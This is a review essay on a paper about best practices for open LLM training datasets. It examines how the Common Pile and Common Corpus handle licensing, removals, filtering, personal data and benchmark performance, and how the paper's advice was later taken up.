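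In the paper's two case studies, EleutherAI planned a fixed dataset, while Pleias planned one that contributors would keep correcting. Pleias had already expanded Common Corpus from public domain works to openly licensed ones. EleutherAI's original plan fits poorly with the paper's advice on removal, even though two of the paper's four leads, Biderman and Aviya Skowron, also worked on EleutherAI's dataset, the Common Pile.

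The Common Pile takes its code from the second version of The Stack, whose builders, BigCode, accept removal requests. But if a programmer asks BigCode to remove a repository today, it stays in the first release of the Common Pile, which has to remain unchanged for researchers to rely on it.

Numbered versions, which EleutherAI now uses, are a reasonable compromise because builders can leave disputed text out of the next version. They still have to decide what to do with the old one. Keeping it online leaves the disputed text available, but withdrawing it prevents anyone without a copy from repeating earlier experiments. Perhaps the best a builder can do is withdraw old versions only for serious problems, such as pirated or dangerous material, and publish a list of what was removed and why. Baack and colleagues call for documenting removals but do not suggest how serious a complaint must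 be to outweigh reproducibility.

Copies of a withdrawn dataset version usually survive because other people have downloaded it, posted it on other sites or built it into their own datasets. Models already trained on it do not change when the original is withdrawn. Baack and colleagues advise dataset builders to consider how many platforms they publish on, since each adds a copy to update. They leave the harm from older versions as an open question.

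Open licensing makes removals harder to enforce. An open dataset is one that others are free to share, among other things, so its builder generally has no right to demand that they delete validly licensed text. Builders who want to be able to recall a dataset have to restrict how others use and share it.

### Terms of use and Harvard's books

Baack and colleagues say that dataset builders should set terms of use only if they have a clear way to enforce them, and should not impose restrictive terms on public domain works.

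Baack and colleagues illustrate this advice with Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL), which let developers forbid particular harmful uses, but the example fits poorly. They report that about 40,000 software and model repositories and 8,000 datasets carry these licenses. A dataset under such a license cannot be openly licensed in the paper's sense, because the license rules out some purposes. They also do not explain how the publisher of such a dataset would learn that someone had broken the terms. RAIL may suit datasets that were never meant to be fully open, and the paper accepts that not every dataset should be, but a newcomer could easily mistake it for an open license.

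Institutional Books breaks the second rule. The Institutional Data Initiative at Harvard's law school library released it in June 2025, the same week EleutherAI released the Common Pile. It contains almost a million public domain books, or 242 billion tokens, from Harvard's collection, which Harvard began scanning with Google in 2006. Greg Leppert, one of the paper's 22 contributors, was the initiative's executive director. Contributors to a paper with 39 authors may not agree with every line, but his involvement suggests that even the group behind the paper had not reached a consensus on public domain works.

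At release, users had to give their contact details and accept terms before downloading the books. The terms allowed only noncommercial use and prohibited users from passing on the dataset or making a derivative that could substitute for it.

The initiative argued that "minor friction" would help it build relationships with users and develop shared norms for managing the data. Alek Tarkowski of Open Future added a reason that the initiative had left mostly unstated. He argued that without limits the largest AI companies would take the books, whereas a library that controls access can negotiate for something in return. He thinks full openness suits EleutherAI, which gathers material from elsewhere, while Harvard has a collection to look after and pay for.

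The objection is that the public already owns these works. A library that adds conditions to out-of-copyright books takes back some of the freedom that the end of copyright was supposed to give everyone. The ban on commercial use also applies to small startups as well as to Google. Harvard's terms are the kind of agreement that Baack and colleagues list among the obstacles to using public domain scans.

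Tarkowski makes a good case for charging large companies for access or limiting how fast they can download. The argument is less convincing for the ban on sharing, which also stops researchers from publishing corrected copies. The terms have a practical advantage over RAIL, since Harvard knows who accepted them and can write to those people if it has to remove a book. But they are probably weak against anyone who gets the scans from somebody else, because that person hasn't agreed to them and the books have no copyright to enforce.

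### Collective control and giving something back

Gated access is easier to defend when contributors ask for it. Participants in Amsterdam described projects that had restricted access at their contributors' request. These datasets tend to be small and personal, such as recordings of living singers. A data trust goes further by giving a legal body the power to manage contributors' rights and preferences on their behalf. Baack and colleagues cite a framework for a dataset of British choral recordings. A choir's members can meet and decide, but it is hard to see who could speak for everyone who wrote two trillion tokens of web text. Even so, Baack and colleagues ask whether groups or platforms should set preferences, since few people will set them page by page.

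Baack and colleagues also want builders to give something back to the people who supply the text. EleutherAI sent the YouTube channels it used transcripts of their videos, and offered Common Crawl its work on identifying Creative Commons pages. These contributions were useful and inexpensive, but they were not payments. On funding, Baack and colleagues mention Wikimedia Enterprise, through which large companies pay for more convenient access to Wikipedia's content, and ask whether technology companies should contribute to the institutions that digitize public domain works. Creative Commons has since proposed that the EU set up a general fund for open information, financed by a levy, without giving individual authors a right to payment. Unlike the Harvard terms, a levy would leave the texts free to use.

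## Filtering the text, training on it, and how the paper was received

Baack and colleagues warn builders against padding a dataset with poor text just because it is openly licensed. They also object that people talk about "high-quality data" without defining it, and they want builders to say what a dataset is for and which values guided the filtering. Because they want every step explained, they also ask builders who paid people to label text to describe the recruitment, working conditions and instructions.

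### What "quality" meant for the Common Pile

Kandpal and colleagues measured the quality of each of their larger sources by training a small model on it and testing the model on standard benchmarks. They gave more weight to the sources whose models scored well, and assumed that their smaller sources were good. A collection of research papers made up 27% of the training text, with every paper repeated six times, while the models saw only a quarter of the patents, the second-largest source. Anyone can repeat this procedure, but it defines good text as text that raises scores on a handful of tests, and they later use the same tests as evidence for the dataset.

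Filtering cut the Common Pile from 7.6 terabytes to 1.8. Most of what was removed was source code. The builders kept a code file only if it was in one of 15 programming languages and a classifier rated it as educational and well documented. They also removed non-English text, badly scanned pages and text that looked toxic.

Filters can also remove useful text. Baack and colleagues give the example of a list of banned words that throws out medical articles about anatomy. The Common Pile's toxicity filter carries a similar risk, because its builders applied classifiers trained on online comments to court decisions, which often describe violent crimes. Filtering removed about 2.7% of the documents in the Caselaw Access Project, a collection of American court decisions, but the published totals don't show how many of those the toxicity filter removed.

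Publishing the filter settings lets outsiders question them. Kandpal and colleagues list the filters for each source, so a reader can see that they screened the Library of Congress books for toxicity but not those from Project Gutenberg, many of which are just as old. Anyone who disagrees with that choice can start from the unfiltered text, which is also available.

Baack and colleagues advise against relying on machine translation to add languages, because the results are poor and miss cultural context, especially for languages with little text online. They are more open to synthetic text, which is written by a model, if builders use it carefully and publish the model, prompts and source material. Kandpal and colleagues exclude synthetic text because nobody has settled whether a builder can put an open license on the output of a model trained on unlicensed text.

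### Common Corpus against the checklist

Langlais and colleagues name six of the paper's practices and say that Common Corpus follows them. Langlais was one of the paper's top contributors, so he is assessing his own dataset against practices he helped write.

The best-supported claim is that the team shares its tools. It has released programs that divide broken text into sections, find and correct scanning errors, and detect toxic language in several languages. Most existing tools work badly outside English, so other builders have a real use for these. (Gienapp and colleagues likewise released filtering code tailored to German.)

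The documentation is good but uneven. Each document has fields for its identifier, license, date and creator. But Langlais and colleagues describe several collections, together more than 100 billion tokens, only as coming from "various sources" that include national libraries. An outsider would have to work backwards from the individual records to rebuild these collections.

Their claim to "follow and record preference signals" is weaker. It rests on the corpus's source addresses and licenses. Baack and colleagues count licenses among the signals, so recording them meets part of the advice, but the corpus's listed metadata fields don't include robots.txt rules, crawl dates or HTTP headers. This omission matters less for scanned library books than it would for web pages.

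Common Corpus is far more diverse than the Common Pile, which is almost entirely English. A little under half of Common Corpus's tokens are English, nine languages have at least 10 billion tokens each, and the builders used no machine translation. The selection still reflects what European libraries have digitized, with 36 billion tokens of Latin and less than half a billion of Hindi. The diversity practice also includes involving local communities, but Langlais and colleagues offer no evidence of that under this heading.

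For quality, they point to filtering out toxic text and correcting scanning errors. Their correction model, built on Meta's Llama 3, is generally faithful to the original, but on badly damaged pages it can act as "a synthetic rewriting tool". No metadata field marks the pages it rewrote. Some of the historical text may therefore be wording predicted by a modern model, which is a problem for anyone studying how people used to write.

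The sixth practice is to avoid capturing sensitive data. Langlais and colleagues say they "remove personally identifiable information", but their filter misses some of it. A standard Microsoft tool found 55–60% of the texts that contained phone numbers, and their custom patterns raised this to 85%. The filter also covers email addresses, bank account numbers, and IP and web addresses, but not health information, which Baack and colleagues mention.

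Pleias replaces the personal details it finds with realistic fakes, so a model still learns what a phone number looks like. But readers of the corpus cannot tell an invented number from a real one that the filter missed. Kandpal and colleagues use visible placeholders instead, though they did not apply this step to US government publications.

### How good is the text for training?

Kandpal and colleagues trained otherwise identical models of 1.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on 28 billion tokens from each of several datasets, then tested them on seven benchmarks. HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most likely continuation of an everyday scene, PIQA tests physical common sense, and ARC consists of school science questions.

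| Training data | Openly licensed? | ARC | HellaSwag | PIQA | Average of all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL3M | Yes | 31.8 | 29.9 | 58.2 | 34.2 |
| Open License Corpus | Mostly | 33.1 | 33.8 | 59.4 | 35.3 |
| Common Corpus | Yes | 34.2 | 33.6 | 61.0 | 35.7 |
| The Pile | No | 37.0 | 35.8 | 66.8 | 38.0 |
| Common Pile, filtered | Yes | 38.0 | 39.9 | 65.8 | 39.2 |
| OSCAR (lightly filtered web text) | No | 35.4 | 40.8 | 69.7 | 39.4 |
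| FineWeb | No | 38.0 | 48.2 | 73.4 | 42.4 |

(The averages here come from the seven published scores. Those printed in the paper are one to two points higher, but the order is the same.)

The filtered Common Pile beat the other three collections of open text on every benchmark, while FineWeb did best on most. The comparison with Common Corpus slightly favored the Common Pile, because Kandpal and colleagues had set their weights using the same group of tests, and because the tests are in English, which makes up less than half of Common Corpus.

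A later comparison, *open-sci-ref-0.02* (Nezhurina, Raj and colleagues, 2025), avoided the language problem by using only the English part of Common Corpus. It also trained models for much longer, on 300 billion tokens. The filtered Common Pile kept its lead, averaging 0.50 across 11 benchmarks compared with 0.47 for Common Corpus. Both still scored below FineWeb-Edu, a set of web text that is not openly licensed, which averaged 0.57.

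*MixtureVitae*, a dataset with cautious licensing, nearly closed that gap. Nguyen, May and colleagues (2025) built it from openly licensed text, sources they judged low-risk, and a large amount of synthetic instruction and reasoning data. It averaged 0.56 in the comparison by Nezhurina and colleagues, who include several of the same people. But the gain came almost entirely from two benchmarks where training on instructions helps. On the other nine, FineWeb-Edu led 0.64 to 0.59.

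MixtureVitae is also not openly licensed in the paper's sense. It includes, for example, government web pages on a fair use argument, and EleutherAI's rule against synthetic text would exclude much of the text that makes it strong. Its result still suggests that some of the Common Pile's deficit comes from the kinds of text it contains rather than from licensing.

### The Comma models

Kandpal and colleagues also trained two 7-billion-parameter models, Comma v0.1-1T on one trillion tokens and Comma v0.1-2T on two trillion. They compared each with models of the same size trained on a similar number of tokens of unlicensed text.

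The first Comma model averaged 54.7 across 11 benchmarks, compared with 54.5 for OpenLLaMA, the best of its five rivals, and 53.4 for Meta's original LLaMA. The second averaged 57.4, ahead of Llama 2 at 55.8 but behind DeepSeek's model at 58.8. These results are strong evidence that developers can train a capable model, at least by 2023 standards, without unlicensed text.

The lead depends on the two programming benchmarks. Without them, the first Comma model averages 58.9, about a point behind four of its five rivals, and the second averages 60.6, behind Llama 2 at 62.1. Kandpal and colleagues also say the first model won on over half of the benchmarks. That is true against the three rivals in their main chart, but against all five it won on five of the 11.

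Both models did badly on HellaSwag and PIQA. The first scored 62.6 on HellaSwag, while the models it was compared with scored between 70.3 and 77.6. Doubling the training raised its score only to 64.4. Kandpal and colleagues cite research that ties HellaSwag scores to text such as personal blogs, tutorials, and pages about hobbies and sports, which the Common Pile largely lacks. The license rule therefore also filters the text, with side effects of the kind Baack and colleagues warn about. It favors writing by people who routinely use open licenses, such as scientists and programmers, over writing by people with hobbies such as gardening.

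The filtered Common Pile also has too little text. It holds roughly 460 billion distinct tokens, estimated from its builders' ratio of bytes to tokens. The builders had to repeat many sources six times to train on one trillion tokens, and some up to 16 times to train on two trillion. They think a mixture designed for the longer run would have done better.

By 2026 the comparisons were badly out of date. Kandpal and colleagues had already included Qwen3 8B, a Chinese model trained on 36 trillion tokens, as a reference point, and it averaged 71.3. According to Held (2026), in *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining*, recent downloadable models are usually trained on 15 to 40 trillion tokens. The Comma results are little help in predicting how well a model trained on openly licensed text would perform at that scale, because nobody has assembled that much of it in one dataset.

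At Pleias, Langlais and colleagues trained smaller models, with 350 million and 1.2 billion parameters, and tested them in many languages. On MultiBLiMP, a test of grammar, the larger model scored 0.797, almost level with Google's Gemma 3 1B at 0.799. It scored 0.526 on choosing a story's ending and 0.541 on matching causes to effects. Gemma scored about 0.59 on both, and guessing would score 0.5. The small models had learned the grammar of many languages but not much reasoning. Langlais and colleagues say that Common Corpus is large enough only for small models.

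### Open data in 2026

Developers have kept training models on the Common Pile. *Anchored Decoding* (2026), a paper on reducing copyright risk, introduced TinyComma, a 1.8-billion-parameter model trained on about 170 billion tokens from the dataset. In the paper's tests, TinyComma beat the other open models of its size but not the Comma models, which are about four times as large.

Larger projects include openly licensed datasets in their training data. Marin, an open project to build language models, started its latest large run with 25 trillion tokens from 152 datasets, including research papers from the Common Pile and Harvard's Institutional Books. Its team sorted the text into 40 topics and five quality levels, then ran more than 1,000 small experiments to decide how much of each to use. Held's write-up describes every stage and links to the code, which fits the recommendations on documentation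 in "Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training."

Marin accepts a dataset if its creator has licensed it permissively or allowed training on it. Most of Marin's text comes from a few large datasets drawn from public archives such as Common Crawl. Under the paper's definition, a license on such a collection is not enough to make the text in it openly licensed, so Marin's pool as a whole does not qualify.

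Even with enough documents, developers would still be short of the tasks they now need most. After pretraining, they improve a model in a stage called post-training, often by letting it attempt tasks and rewarding success. Hall (2026), in *There is no posttraining data commons*, argues that the internet left behind a vast store of documents but no comparable store of tasks. A usable task needs a goal, tools, a way to grade the result, and a setting that can be reset.

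Software comes closest, because programmers already record their work in detail, but most of the raw material is still unusable. Hall gives the history of SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks. Its makers collected about 90,000 proposed code changes and got 2,294 tasks from them. OpenAI then hired 93 developers to check 1,699 of the tasks, who flagged more than two-thirds. A later audit found faults in about a sixth of the 500 tasks that OpenAI had approved.

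The paper's advice only partly applies here, because most of it concerns finding existing text and establishing its license, whereas tasks of this kind have to be built. Baack and colleagues' rules on synthetic data and documentation would still apply, but their hardest problem, working out who owns a text, matters less when the builder has written it. Neither of the paper's two main datasets provides enough of these tasks. The Common Pile includes a few gigabytes of small task datasets, and Langlais and colleagues say Common Corpus contains no instruction data.

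### Who took up the advice

The clearest use of the paper came from people close to it. Kandpal and colleagues, who built the Common Pile, cite it for the ethical problems with scraped text and as a record of their consultations with the open-data community. Five of the paper's 39 authors also worked on the Common Pile, which the Mozilla Foundation helped fund. Common Corpus's builders adopted the checklist and thank both Mozilla and EleutherAI for help. Because the paper had drawn heavily on these two projects, their teams' agreement with it is weak evidence of wider influence.

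The datasets have been used and discussed more widely than the paper's advice. Kandpal and colleagues published at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, and outside teams now use both datasets for training or as standard points of comparison. Press and bloggers also responded mainly to the data and the models. Willison (2025), in *Comma v0.1 1T and 2T*, welcomed the models as promising and long overdue. The Decoder, an AI news site, judged that the dataset would have to grow substantially to compete with the biggest commercial models. Weinberg's objection about crediting authors likewise concerned open datasets in general.

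The paper's vocabulary has not become standard either. Nguyen and colleagues sort their text into three tiers of legal risk, unrelated to the paper's three tiers of openness, and call the whole collection "permissive-first". Marin's team describes its pool as permissively licensed. These labels blur the distinction that Baack and colleagues tried hardest to make clear, between a dataset's license and the licenses of its contents.

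### A safe harbor and public money

Baack and colleagues also proposed that lawmakers create a safe harbor for licensing errors. Volunteers would benefit most, since many open projects have no lawyer and no legal entity to take responsibility.

Langlais and colleagues list several projects that disappeared after complaints. The developer of GEITje, a Dutch language model, withdrew it over its training data, and MATH, a widely used benchmark, was removed from Hugging Face after a copyright notice. A safe harbor would help a dataset builder who had trusted a false CC BY label, but it would not have protected Books3, because nobody could honestly mistake pirated books for licensed ones.

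The paper does not specify how long the grace period should be or what a builder must do to qualify for it. Marin partly solves the problem of surviving copies because its software downloads each dataset from the creator's own page, so anything removed there is also removed from Marin the next time someone runs the software. After a removal, however, nobody can reproduce the earlier mixture exactly. Lawmakers could reasonably limit the protection to builders who keep dated license records and pass removals on, which would give builders a practical reason to follow the paper's advice on documentation.

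Baack and colleagues also argue that governments should help fund open datasets as public goods, and suggest that governments could require public institutions to use only open models. Common Corpus has come closest to getting this kind of support. It is part of Current AI, an initiative to develop the building blocks of AI in the public interest, and it received help from the French Ministry of Culture and computing time from France's national supercomputing agency. The Common Pile relied on a mix of sources, including the Mozilla Foundation, the venture capital firm Sutter Hill Ventures, a Canadian research council and a US national laboratory.

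Grants and computing time can be enough to release a dataset, but answering removal requests and correcting licenses requires staff for as long as people use it. Baack and colleagues list how to fund this long-term work as an open question.
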